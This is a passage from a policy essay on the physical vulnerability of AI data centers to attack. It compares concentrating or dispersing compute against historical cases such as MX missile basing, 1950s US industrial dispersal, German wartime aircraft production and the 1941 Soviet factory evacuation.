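| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Together these five sites have 4.4 gigawatts of power capacity, or 28 percent of the tracked total. If their chips are about as efficient as those at the other sites, they hold roughly 13 percent of world AI compute. Destroying all five would badly damage four or five companies and might well stop several training runs, but about seven-eighths of the world's capacity would remain. Colossus 2 alone has more than ten times the power capacity of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit, and is worth about $47 billion at Epoch's standard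 cost.

Since mid-2024, the record for IT power at one site has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more with each watt. If the power trend continued, the largest site would reach about 4 gigawatts by May 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as the largest planned site, with 2.3 gigawatts expected by then. Epoch includes only projects already under construction, so either growth will slow or someone will build a larger site that Epoch doesn't yet count.

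When the record for the largest site rises, one raid can destroy more compute, and a company can fit a bigger training run in one place. Compute is not necessarily becoming more concentrated, though, because the largest site's share stays the same if total capacity grows as fast.

Epoch's definition of a site also affects target counts. As a rule of thumb, Epoch treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. One entry in its database could therefore be a single target for a large nuclear weapon but a dozen targets for drones.

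The data have other gaps. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and its coverage is thinner outside the United States. Sites under 100 megawatts are hard to find, though together they could hold a lot of compute. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its site power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are of capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. A government with its own spy satellites would presumably know more. Even commercial images show the cooling units, backup generators and substations that Epoch uses to identify AI data centers, and losing that equipment would shut a data center down.

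Satellite images can't show who is using the chips inside a data center, or for what. Cloud companies often keep their arrangements with AI developers secret, and a site can run many jobs at once. An attacker trying to stop one project might hit the intended campus and find that the training run was somewhere else, or destroy the work of companies it did not mean to harm.

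## How did the United States choose between silos, shelters and mobile missiles for the MX?

An attacker who can't tell which campus is running a project has to guess or strike several. The US Air Force once tried to create the same problem for anyone attacking its missiles. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. The MX was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that was 71 feet long, weighed 192,000 pounds and carried ten warheads. US officials and politicians argued for more than a decade about where to put the missiles, and the Air Force eventually lowered 50 of them into old silos.

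### Why concrete lost to precision

The United States began looking for a new way to base its missiles because its existing silos looked less and less safe. It kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos that could withstand a blast pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). From the late 1960s, engineers could put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, so one attacking missile could threaten several silos. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), American analysts often assumed that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could aim two warheads at every silo.

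The standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2)

The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and the circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) puts the LR of a half-megaton Soviet warhead against a Minuteman silo at roughly 300 meters and the warhead's CEP at 250 meters. The ratio of LR to CEP is then 1.2, its square is 1.44, and P is 63 percent. If the CEP is 400 meters instead, the ratio falls to 0.75 and P to 32 percent.

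| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads | Two warheads, each with a 25% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 32% | 54% | 43% |
| 250 m | 63% | 86% | 72% |
| 125 m | 98% | over 99% | 93% |

Strengthening silos could not keep up with improvements in missile accuracy for long. Close to a nuclear explosion, blast pressure falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so halving the lethal radius requires a silo about eight times as strong. To cancel an improvement in accuracy from 400 to 250 meters, the United States would have had to strengthen a thousand silos from 2,000 to about 8,000 psi.

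The fear that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos turned out to be about ten years early. American intelligence estimated that the missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 had a CEP of 220 to 280 meters, but Podvig found Soviet records that showed 350 to 400 meters. Missiles with a CEP of 220 meters did not enter service until 1988. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos barely reached in 1991 the level that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

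Bunn and Tsipis also pointed out that a Soviet planner would have had reason to doubt that an attack would work. The formula treats misses as random, but some errors are correlated across many warheads. If a map misplaced a whole missile field, or the winds over it were unusual, every warhead sent there would tend to miss in the same direction, and firing 2,000 of them would not average the error out. The first explosions could also wreck warheads arriving later (an effect known as fratricide). They concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles.

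### A shell game with 4,600 shelters

Under Carter's plan, each shelter had to withstand explosions at neighboring shelters about a mile away, but not a direct hit. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. A huge truck would drive to each one, leaving the missile in one shelter and decoys of the same weight in the other 22.

The fullest public study of the plan is *MX Missile Basing* (1981), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. It assumed that each Soviet warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. If W warheads are aimed at W different shelters out of N, the share of missiles that survives is therefore 1 − 0.85W/N. The same assumption can be used to calculate how many missiles survive if the attacker learns which shelters hold them or has warheads to spare.

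| What the attacker knows | Warheads used | Missiles expected to survive, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about locations | 2,700 | 100 |
| Nothing about locations | 4,600 | 30 |
| Which half of each cluster holds the missile | 2,300 | 30 |
| The exact shelters | 200 | 30 |
| The exact shelters | 400 | 4 or 5 |
| Nothing about locations, after a buildup | 7,000 | 17 |

An attacker who didn't know which shelters held the missiles would have needed 23 times as many warheads to destroy them all. If the locations had leaked, the United States would have been left with 200 missiles in shelters much weaker than silos. A partial leak would also have been serious. OTA noted that if a sensor could tell a truck carrying the missile from one carrying a decoy, a single device planted in the middle of a cluster would show which half to attack.

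The missile could be detected in many ways. A loaded truck would have weighed 1.6 million pounds and measurably tilted the ground around it. The missile and its launcher disturbed the local magnetic field and released traces of chemicals, and the warheads emitted gamma rays and neutrons. Decoys had to match some of these signs, shielding had to block others, and crews had to spend the same time doing the same things at every shelter. OTA thought this might well work, but that no one could be confident of it before full-scale tests. Even after those tests, the Soviet Union might work out where the missiles were without the United States finding out.

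The attacker could also build more warheads. OTA projected from the trends of the 1970s that the Soviet Union could have up to 7,000 warheads available for the MX by 1990 and up to 12,000 by 1995. Because one in 23 shelters held a missile, about 2,300 shelters had to survive an attack for the United States to have 100 missiles left. It would therefore have to build 2,300 shelters plus 0.85 for each attacking warhead, or 8,250 shelters for 7,000 warheads and 12,500 for 12,000.

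OTA estimated that expanding to 8,250 shelters and about 360 missiles would have raised the cost through 2000 from $43 billion to $62 billion in 1980 dollars. That is about $4.4 million for each additional Soviet warhead. The Soviet Union could add warheads fairly cheaply by fitting more and smaller ones to the large missiles it already had. It could also decide later, because the United States would have had to commit by 1983 or 1984 to building 2,000 shelters a year to have enough by about 1991, before it knew what the Soviet Union would build.

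### The five options that looked feasible

OTA examined in detail eleven ways of basing the MX and found five that were feasible and gave the missiles a reasonable chance of survival. None could protect many missiles much before the end of the 1980s.

| Option | Cost through about 2000, in 1980 dollars | Endurance after an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelters | $43 billion | Many months | A leak, or too few shelters |
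| Shelters with missile defense | $10–15 billion more, against the 1990 threat | Uncertain against a second attack | The defenses must be hidden too |
| Silos, launching before impact | About $20 billion less than the others | None | Minutes to decide |
| Small submarines | $39 billion | One to four months | Slow to build |
| Large aircraft | About $40 billion | Five to eight hours | Depends on warning |

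The missile defense relied on secrecy to make a few interceptors more effective. In each cluster of 23 shelters, a hidden unit would defend only the shelter that held the missile. The attacker would not know which one that was, so it would have to send two warheads to every shelter, using 46 warheads instead of 23 to destroy one missile. The unit had to look like a missile to Soviet sensors and keep working while nuclear weapons exploded nearby. The plan would also have required the United States to amend or leave the 1972 treaty that limited such defenses.

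Launching the missiles before incoming warheads hit would have needed no new construction beyond better warning and communications systems. But a president would have had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, relying on remote sensors.

Under the aircraft option, about 75 planes carrying two missiles each would wait on runways in the central United States and take off at the first warning. Missiles from Soviet submarines could arrive within 15 minutes, so most of the force could be lost if takeoff were delayed by a few minutes. Planes that escaped would soon need to land and refuel, and the attacker could destroy the airfields. Keeping the planes in the air all the time would have cost $80–100 billion.

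The submarines look like the best choice on survivability alone. OTA imagined 51 diesel-electric boats with four missiles each, about 28 of them at sea at any time. It found no existing or foreseeable technology that would have let the Soviet Union attack them effectively, and more Soviet warheads would not have helped. The first boat would have been safe as soon as it sailed, whereas the shelters would have protected little until they outnumbered the warheads available to attack them. But the Air Force opposed the idea and the Navy showed little interest. Another, strategic objection was that well over half of the American strategic force would have been at sea, where one breakthrough in detecting submarines might have exposed all of it.

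OTA rejected road-mobile basing because of the missile's size. A vehicle for the MX would have weighed 500,000 to 600,000 pounds and been about 160 feet long, but no state allowed more than 100,000 pounds on its highways, even with a special permit. Trains could have carried the missile, but they would have had to share busy single-track lines with freight and been exposed to accidents and sabotage. Tunnels thousands of feet deep would have protected it well, but crews might have needed days or weeks to dig it out.

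### From the desert to the old silos

The shelters also needed the consent of the people who lived around them. Construction would have brought in 25,000 to 40,000 workers, and perhaps 250,000 people in all, including families and services. OTA expected shelters, roads and support buildings to disrupt 200 square miles directly and warned that the damage could spread to thousands of square miles of rangeland. Estimates it commissioned of fallout deaths from a Soviet attack on the shelters ranged from under 5 million to over 20 million, depending on the wind. Many of those people would probably have died anyway, because a real attack would also have hit other missile fields and bases. The shelters would probably have added from under 1 million to 5 million deaths.

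Two Republican senators, Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah, asked for the hearings that opened in May 1980, which are recorded in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980). A year later the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest church in Utah, opposed the shelter plan. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* describes the review that President Ronald Reagan's defense secretary ordered in March 1981 as a bad sign for the missile's supporters, because it reopened the whole question of basing. Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981.

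In November 1982, Reagan next proposed Dense Pack, which was nearly the opposite of dispersal: 100 missiles in 100 very hard silos built close together. The designers hoped that the first warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them, an effect called fratricide, and that some missiles would survive. Nobody had shown that silos could be made hard enough or knew how reliable fratricide would be, and Congress withheld the money.

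In January 1983 Reagan gave the problem to a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, a kind of basing the program had spent years trying to avoid. It justified this by treating the silos and the bombers as one force. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, warheads would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before the silos, leaving the United States time to fire its missiles. If the Soviet Union delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the bombers would have time to take off after the Soviet ICBMs were launched.

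That argument worked only while the two forces failed in different ways, and the commission did not expect silos to stay reasonably safe beyond the end of the century. It therefore also proposed a small missile of about 15 tons with a single warhead, soon known as Midgetman. An attacker might use two warheads to destroy an MX in its silo and eliminate ten. Against Midgetman, each attacking warhead could destroy at most one, and a 15-ton missile could also travel by road. The move to smaller targets was the commission's most lasting idea. The commission thought the desert shelters would have survived reasonably well, but doubted that adding shelters would clearly cost the United States less than adding warheads would cost the Soviet Union.

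Reagan endorsed the commission's package on April 19, 1983, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his call to put the 100 missiles in silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. John Deutch, a member of the commission, said in WGBH's *The Nuclear Age Tapes A12112-A12113 John Deutch* that the problem had been the basing, not the missile. Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package" but thought much less of it as a guide to force planning. Both descriptions seem right. The commission's reasoning about bombers had been available for years and became persuasive once every other plan had failed.

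Congress then halved the deployment to 50 missiles. Zwart (2012) attributes this to rivalry between the services, competition for money, changing strategy, arms control, and the fight between Reagan and the missile's opponents in Congress. The Air Force later proposed moving the 50 missiles onto trains that would leave their bases in a crisis, while it developed an armored truck to carry a smaller missile, Midgetman. President George H. W. Bush canceled the trains and the truck in September 1991 and Midgetman a few months later. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and American submarines still made the vulnerability of the silos tolerable, as they had all along.

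### Can a moving missile still hide?

The Soviet Union did deploy mobile ICBMs. By 1990, according to Podvig's figures, it had 33 on trains and 288 single-warhead Topol missiles on trucks, together 23 percent of its ICBM force. Russia still relies heavily on road-mobile missiles, as does China, although China has also built hundreds of new silos in recent years.

Missile trucks are fragile, so their protection depends on the attacker not knowing where they are. OTA calculated that a one-megaton explosion would destroy a truck from about three miles away, even if the truck could withstand 10 psi. Attacking every suitable American highway would have taken 13,000 one-megaton warheads, but an attacker who can see the trucks needs to cover only the roads they could have reached since the last sighting. For 100 convoys moving at 40 miles per hour, OTA estimated that this would take 330 warheads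 if they hit half an hour after the last sighting, and 660 if they hit after an hour.

If a launcher can leave the road, the area it could be in grows with the square of the delay. At an average of 40 miles per hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in about 20,000 square miles after two hours, and destroying it would take roughly 800 one-megaton warheads. After half an hour the area is only 1,250 square miles, and about 50 warheads would be enough. Few vehicles could keep up that pace across country, so the real numbers would be smaller, but a mobile force still depends heavily on the attacker's sensors being slow.

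Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that this advantage and the protection of silos are both eroding. A summary of their article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. In the silo formula, that means the ratio of lethal radius to CEP has risen about fivefold. Lieber and Press note that the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send what they find to commanders much faster. They add that for periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. They conclude that it should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid cutting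 its own.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, traces Lieber and Press's collaboration back more than a decade, to an article that also questioned whether arsenals were secure. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018), in *New Era or New Error?*, debated the pair's new article, and Lieber and Press replied. Earlier work gives two reasons for caution. First, American intelligence overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and saw a threat ten years too soon. Second, the doubts that Bunn and Tsipis raised about hitting silos apply even more to moving targets, because an attack on a mobile arsenal has to find nearly every launcher at about the same time. OTA thought that clouds and countermeasures would make it risky to rely on satellites to find them. Radar works through cloud, but the defender can still use tunnels, decoys and jamming.

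Lieber and Press concede part of this. The Belfer Center summary calls finding concealed forces "a major challenge" and accepts that countries can still deploy arsenals that would survive. Its more modest claim, that powerful states will manage this while weaker ones with small arsenals struggle, is more convincing. Finding every launcher gets harder as their number grows, and a large country has more room to hide them.

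### What carries over to computing

The MX plan depended on making an empty shelter look like a full one. A shelter needed only 10 to 20 kilowatts at full operating power, according to OTA, so the Air Force could install insulation and dummy electrical loads in the empty ones. At 20 kilowatts each, all 4,600 shelters would have drawn 92 megawatts, less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, which its cooling equipment has to release outdoors. A convincing decoy would need the same grid connection and cooling equipment as the real site and use about as much power. Giving one 100-megawatt data center 22 such decoys would take another 2,200 megawatts. A missile launcher can also be hidden in a forest, but a large cluster can't keep working away from its power supply.

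Hiding the work among real data centers would make more sense. If any of 20 sites could be running an important project, the other 19 help conceal it while doing useful work of their own. But an attacker that hits the wrong site still destroys useful capacity, unlike one that hits an empty shelter, so this kind of secrecy protects a particular project much better than it protects national capacity.

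Compute is also easier to replace than missiles. An ICBM destroyed in the first half hour of a nuclear war could not be replaced, but the owner of a damaged data center can repair it, buy new chips or rent capacity elsewhere. Computing also has to continue day after day, so a system like the MX aircraft, which would be safe for only a few hours, would be of little use except to give operators time to copy files and move work.

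The silo formula also applies to conventional weapons, but the distances are shorter. Suppose that a small warhead has to land within ten meters of a transformer to destroy it. It has a 16 percent chance of doing so with a CEP of 20 meters, and a 94 percent chance with a CEP of five meters. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces predicted in 1983 that very accurate non-nuclear weapons might become able to destroy fixed targets that had once seemed vulnerable only to nuclear weapons. Silos are still much harder to destroy than a transformer or cooling unit standing in the open. *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) compares the ground motion from nuclear bursts with that from conventional bombs that explode underground, to find how close a bomb must get to threaten the missile inside a silo.

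Against conventional weapons, buildings that share no power or cooling can stand much closer together than the MX shelters and still be separate targets. But the defender can rely less on the attacker's uncertainty. Bunn and Tsipis thought uncertainty would be a powerful deterrent to a Soviet first strike because the strike would have been a single enormous gamble. An attacker using drones can look at the damage after each raid and send more drones the next night, as Ukraine could against Yandex.

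## What came of dispersing industry against atomic attack?

The American attempt to spread out industry after 1945 is in some ways a closer precedent for compute than the MX missile, because factories, like data centers, have to work every day. The government used tax breaks, loans and defense contracts to persuade companies to build new plants outside the big cities, so that one atomic bomb could not destroy many of them.

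### The ten-mile rule

Galison, in *War against the Center* (2001), traces the dispersal policy to the Americans who studied the bombing of Germany and Japan. They found that Hiroshima's major factories all stood at the edge of the city and had escaped serious damage. By 1946 they were urging a partial dispersal of American cities. In September 1948 the National Security Resources Board (NSRB), which advised the president on mobilizing for war, published guidance on plant location, warning that dense clusters of plants made inviting targets and that plants built farther apart would survive better.

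Few companies acted on that advice. In *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, Truman (1951) noted that companies were spending about $18 billion a year on new plants and equipment, largely in areas already highly industrialized. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War had begun. President Truman ordered federal agencies to favor dispersed sites when they awarded defense contracts, tax relief, emergency loans and scarce building materials. He aimed the order mainly at new and expanding industries, because breaking up existing centers would have reduced production too much.

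Under the NSRB's standards, a new industrial area should be 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialized part of a city, and equally far from major military installations. Hills or strong construction could justify a shorter distance. The areas had to be small enough, and far enough apart, not to become targets themselves. Ideally each would have more than one transport route and more than one power source.

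Local planners mapped each "potential A-bomb target zone" by following a guidebook that the Commerce Department issued in 1952. They first marked every defense-related plant with more than 100 workers on its busiest shift. Then they moved a transparent circle, representing the area one bomb would destroy, over the map to find places where it enclosed 16,000 of those workers. They joined the centers of these circles to form an outline, and did the same for circles containing 200,000 residents. The two outlines together formed the target zone, and new plants were supposed to be built at least ten miles beyond its edge. Galison's text gives the circle's diameter as four miles, but his captions give four miles as its radius.

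A company that wanted tax relief had to submit such a map with its application for a "certificate of necessity". The certificate let it deduct a plant's cost from its taxable income over five years instead of the plant's normal life. Suppose a $10 million plant would otherwise have been written off evenly over 20 years. At the 52 percent corporate tax rate of the mid-1950s and a 5 percent interest rate, the faster deductions were worth about $1.3 million, or an eighth of the plant's cost.

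A factory 15 miles outside a city needs workers who live nearby. Project East River, a 1952 study for the federal government, proposed federal help with roads, schools, water and sewers in new satellite towns. It also recommended building ring roads like Boston's Route 128, with defense plants along them, and making dispersal a condition of federal defense insurance.

### Resistance and results

In July 1951 a coalition from New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the Great Lakes defeated a proposal by Albert Rains, a congressman from Alabama, to force new defense plants into less populated inland areas. When Truman issued his order a few weeks later, the House Republican leader, Joe Martin of Massachusetts, accused him of flouting the will of Congress, according to TIME's *Spread Out*. Senator Theodore Green of Rhode Island objected that compact industrial areas were easier to defend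 than scattered plants.

Truman had avoided the most divisive part of Rains's idea. His policy allowed companies to disperse within their local marketing areas, and the NSRB promised not to build up one region at another's expense. A move of 10 or 20 miles threatened the Northeast much less than a move to Alabama, but it left the new plants much closer to the likely targets.

The regional fight resumed in 1956, when Senators Wallace Bennett of Utah and Prescott Bush of Connecticut debated dispersal (Dodge, 2025, *Geographic Resilience Under the Defense Production Act*). Bennett warned that two hydrogen bombs could destroy a third of the country's steelmaking capacity. Bush replied that dispersal would separate plants from skilled workers and managers, lower production, and leave the government paying for housing and services in undeveloped places. Bennett won, and the law began requiring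 agencies that helped finance industrial plants to apply the principle of dispersal "when practicable". The clause was still in force in 2025, though Dodge notes that Congress never gave the government real tools to carry it out.

The available figures measure activity better than they measure protection. By early 1956 the government had approved 58 local surveys, equivalent to about a third of the 168 metropolitan areas it had most wanted to cover. By June 1955 projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief, about 20 months of industrial investment at the rate Truman had cited. Both figures come from Galison, and neither measures how much new plant met the spacing standard, which Truman's order applied only as far as was practicable.

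The results disappointed people involved in the effort. A 1955 review of Project East River's recommendations found little progress in making cities less vulnerable and acknowledged that the project had underestimated the political and economic obstacles. Ptak (2015) quotes the record of a congressional civil defense hearing for 1960, which found "no active program of dispersion".

### The hydrogen bomb

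The spacing rules were out of date almost as soon as planners began to apply them. In July 1952, four months before the first full-scale American hydrogen bomb test, the RAND economists Hitch and Capron estimated in *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (1952) that a 25-megaton hydrogen bomb would flatten all housing within seven miles and cause extensive damage well beyond that. A plant outside the ten-mile line might remain standing but have no workers, electricity or water.

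Hitch and Capron considered dispersing the whole economy and rejected it. If the United States spent everything it produced beyond its current level of consumption, including the money for new weapons, it could have a dispersed economy by 1960 that was somewhat smaller than the existing one. The Soviet Union could respond by attacking whatever was still concentrated, whether cities or a few basic industries, or by building more bombs, which Hitch and Capron expected to become cheap and plentiful.

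They thought stockpiling finished military equipment might be better, because the forces could fight from it for a year or two whichever factories the enemy had hit. They also favored dispersing bombers and other military forces, which was much cheaper than moving cities. They accepted that scattered sites might be harder to defend, but this worried them less than it worried Green, because dispersal raised the number of bombs the enemy had to deliver while air defenses reduced the number that got through.

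Fallout made dispersal distances of 10 or 20 miles look even less adequate. The American Bravo test, a 15-megaton explosion in the Pacific in March 1954, spread dangerous fallout over roughly 7,000 square miles. Plants well beyond the blast could therefore become unsafe to work in, depending on the wind.

### Did the policy create the suburbs?

Galison argues that the fear of bombing helped push American industry and population outward. The government paid companies to move and taught them to see their cities as targets, while Project East River promoted the ring roads that made the outskirts accessible. He accepts that housing shortages, land prices, racial tension and better transport were already driving people out of the cities. *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning*, a thesis on the same movement, calls the bomb a powerful argument for low-density development,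 highways and urban renewal.

Other evidence suggests that the policy mostly followed an existing trend. Hitch and Capron wrote in 1952 that American cities were already spreading out and that the NSRB was in effect encouraging this. They expected even ten years of such measures to provide only modest protection. A Tropics of Meta review (2011) of a book by the historian Margaret O'Mara describes the movement of research laboratories to the suburbs as "practically over-determined". Companies wanted attractive surroundings to recruit scientists and wanted to escape traffic and crime.

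The second view seems more convincing for housing and research. Factories are a harder case, because Truman found no pronounced movement of industry away from the old centers between 1945 and 1951, so the subsidies had something to change. Measuring their effect would require comparing companies that received tax relief with similar companies that did not, which Galison does not attempt. Dodge credits the federal commitment to dispersal with shifting manufacturing toward the South and West, but this is hard to reconcile with his point that the law lacked real tools. He also cites low wages and anti-union policies in the South as part of the explanation.

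### German aircraft factories under bombing

Germany had to disperse its aircraft industry while it was being bombed, but the industry began with some advantages. Before the war, the Air Ministry had placed new plants in open country and limited most buildings to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant consisted of several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. The industry also had at least twice the capacity it needed, because most factories ran only one shift. After heavy raids in the second half of 1943, the government split production among hundreds of sites, and in February 1944 it made dispersal compulsory.

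German aircraft production rose anyway, to 39,807 deliveries in 1944, when Allied intelligence had expected 22,440. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) attributes the increase mainly to expansion plans that the Germans had made before the heaviest raids. Dispersal did make the industry harder to find, and Allied intelligence about it deteriorated.

The Survey estimated that bombing kept Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, a quarter of what the industry could otherwise have produced. Reported production was 53,000. About half of the loss came from destroyed plants. The other half, roughly 9,000 aircraft or an eighth of potential output, came from moving the work and running it inefficiently afterward. The Survey thought Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft overall if it had left the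 industry where it was, so dispersal may have been justified. But dispersal reduced output enough that the Survey considered the bombing worthwhile even if it had done nothing except force the Germans to disperse.

By late 1944 the larger problem was transport. Some manufacturers made parts of one aircraft several hundred miles apart and brought them together for final assembly. When Allied bombing wrecked the railways, undamaged assembly plants ran short of engines and other components, and production collapsed. The Survey concluded that "dispersal defeated itself". Germany then tried to bring plants back together underground, but started too late to help much.

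Splitting one production process among several sites leaves it more vulnerable than having several sites that can each do the whole job. Suppose each of five sites has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving an attack. If the product needs a part from every site, production has a 0.8^5, or 33 percent, chance of continuing. If any one site can make the whole product, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97 percent, though a lone survivor may produce only a fifth of the former output.

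The Germans benefited from duplication too. In May 1944 bombers destroyed the only plant supplying Focke-Wulf with the tail assemblies for one of its fighters. Two other companies built the same fighter under license, and the committee overseeing its production sent Focke-Wulf spare assemblies from their reserves. Ben Moreell, chairman of the American steel company Jones & Laughlin, partly overlooked the value of duplication in 1954 when he presented a $10 billion plan to disperse a quarter of American steelmaking. Each new plant would have performed a single function. He wanted each to have at least three ways to transport its products, but the system would still have depended on many plants working together.

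AI sites that each serve users independently resemble the licensed aircraft makers. Sites that share one training run are more like the scattered parts factories, because each site depends on network links to the others.

The Survey's account of physical damage is also relevant to data centers. Heavy machine tools often survived when a building collapsed around them, and workers could dig them out and reuse them. Motors and electrical controls were much more vulnerable, especially to fire. German officials also feared that the Allies would concentrate on power stations, which Germany could not disperse and had great trouble repairing, but the Allies used only 0.5 percent of their bombs on the electrical industry.

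### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union began moving factories away from the front. By the official Soviet count, 1,523 plants went east between July and November, mostly to the Urals, the Volga region, Siberia and Central Asia. About 1,200 of them were working again by the middle of 1942. The tank factory from Kharkov, among the fastest, completed its first 25 tanks at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals in December, less than ten weeks after the last engineers left Kharkov. It built them largely from parts it had brought along.

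The move saved a large part of Soviet industry, but it cut production when the army needed it most. Aircraft output in November 1941 was less than a third of the September figure. The factories recovered partly because the Urals were beyond the reach of sustained German bombing, while Germany had no comparable refuge in 1944. Many evacuated Soviet plants could also share the buildings and power supplies of existing ones.

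A nuclear war would not have allowed months for such an evacuation. A Soviet civil defense text recommended dispersing industry, but OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* found little evidence that the Soviet Union adopted dispersal as national policy. China did build industry inland before any attack, in the Third Front campaign that began in the 1960s.

Yandex's relocation of its supercomputers in 2026 was a small version of the Soviet evacuation, and it too depended on a site with enough power and cooling for the machines. An owner who waits until after an attack avoids paying for dispersal if no attack comes, and can see which places the enemy can reach. But waiting works only if the equipment survives, the roads stay open and another site is ready.

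### Who pays for the extra sites

Building separate sites in advance costs the owner money every year, while much of the benefit goes to the country. Epoch AI's standard cost for one gigawatt of data center capacity is $38 billion. Suppose that dividing it among several sites adds 10 percent, or $3.8 billion, and that an attack would destroy all of a single campus but only half of the dispersed capacity. Dispersal would then save the owner $19 billion in an attack, so it would be worth paying for only if the owner thought the chance of attack was above 20 percent. If the country's loss would be three times the value of the buildings and equipment, the country should be willing to pay if the chance is above about 7 percent.

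A subsidy can close that gap. The tax relief in the 1950s example, worth an eighth of a plant's cost, would more than cover a 10 percent penalty. But it would also go to companies that had already chosen separate sites for cheaper land or power, as may have happened often in the 1950s. Paying those companies would buy the government no additional protection.

Truman's policy of dispersing only new plants could work much faster for compute than it did for factories. In an industry that grows by 5 percent a year and keeps its old plants, such a rule takes 28 years to cover three-quarters of capacity, but it would take two years if computing capacity doubled annually. The rule would have to start before most of the construction and remain adequate as weapons improved, which Truman's did not.

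Separate buildings may also share a weakness even when they are far apart. Dodge describes an equipment failure in July 2024 that involved 60 data centers in Fairfax County, Virginia, and almost caused a blackout across the region. The NSRB's advice to choose sites with alternative power supplies would help those data centers more than its ten-mile line.

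## Can a few large campuses be fortified?

Spreading data centers out gives a country more sites to guard. The opposite approach is to keep the most important compute on a few large campuses and protect those well.

### The case for concentration

The best arguments for concentration come from people who worry mainly about theft. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out how an AI company could protect its most capable models from the world's strongest intelligence services. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from leading AI companies. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights.

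The draft would require every system with direct access to a protected model to sit in a "weight enclave", and each enclave would have to fit inside one facility. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorized people would have to be there at all times. Every entrance would have two interlocking doors to stop anyone from following a colleague in. Each additional facility would need its own doors, alarms and vetted staff.

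The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who defeats every other control still cannot get the weights out quickly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because the files are so large that nobody could memorize them or pass them on in conversation. The task force has not yet chosen a limit, but at one megabit per second, copying the four terabytes of Meta's two-trillion-weight model would take about a year.

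The same limit would cripple a training run divided between two enclaves, because the enclaves would normally have to exchange updates of roughly that size repeatedly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training "may prove infeasible". They speculate about carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day. Keeping the whole run on one campus avoids the problem and gives the chips the shortest and fastest links.

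Physical protection also gets cheaper when compute is concentrated. A square campus of ten square miles has a perimeter of about 13 miles, while ten separate square campuses of one square mile each have a combined perimeter of 40 miles. Concentration also helps air defense. Suppose a country has 200 short-range interceptors, each able to stop one drone. If they all defend one campus, a raid of 100 drones fails. If the country divides them equally among ten distant campuses, 80 of those drones get through to whichever campus the attacker chooses, but the other nine campuses are untouched. If the attacker can send 300 drones at the single campus, 100 get through and the country has no other campus to use.

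The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* argues for stronger physical defenses. It proposes that the US government designate "National Compute Nodes", clusters of data centers that matter to both the economy and the armed forces, and defend them about as well as strategic ports and air bases. It also recommends placing the nodes in different regions, so that no single disaster, cyberattack or grid failure could paralyze the government. The SL5 draft likewise allows a company to have several enclaves. Both proposals therefore support having several well-defended sites rather than putting most of a country's compute on one campus.

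### How far protection works

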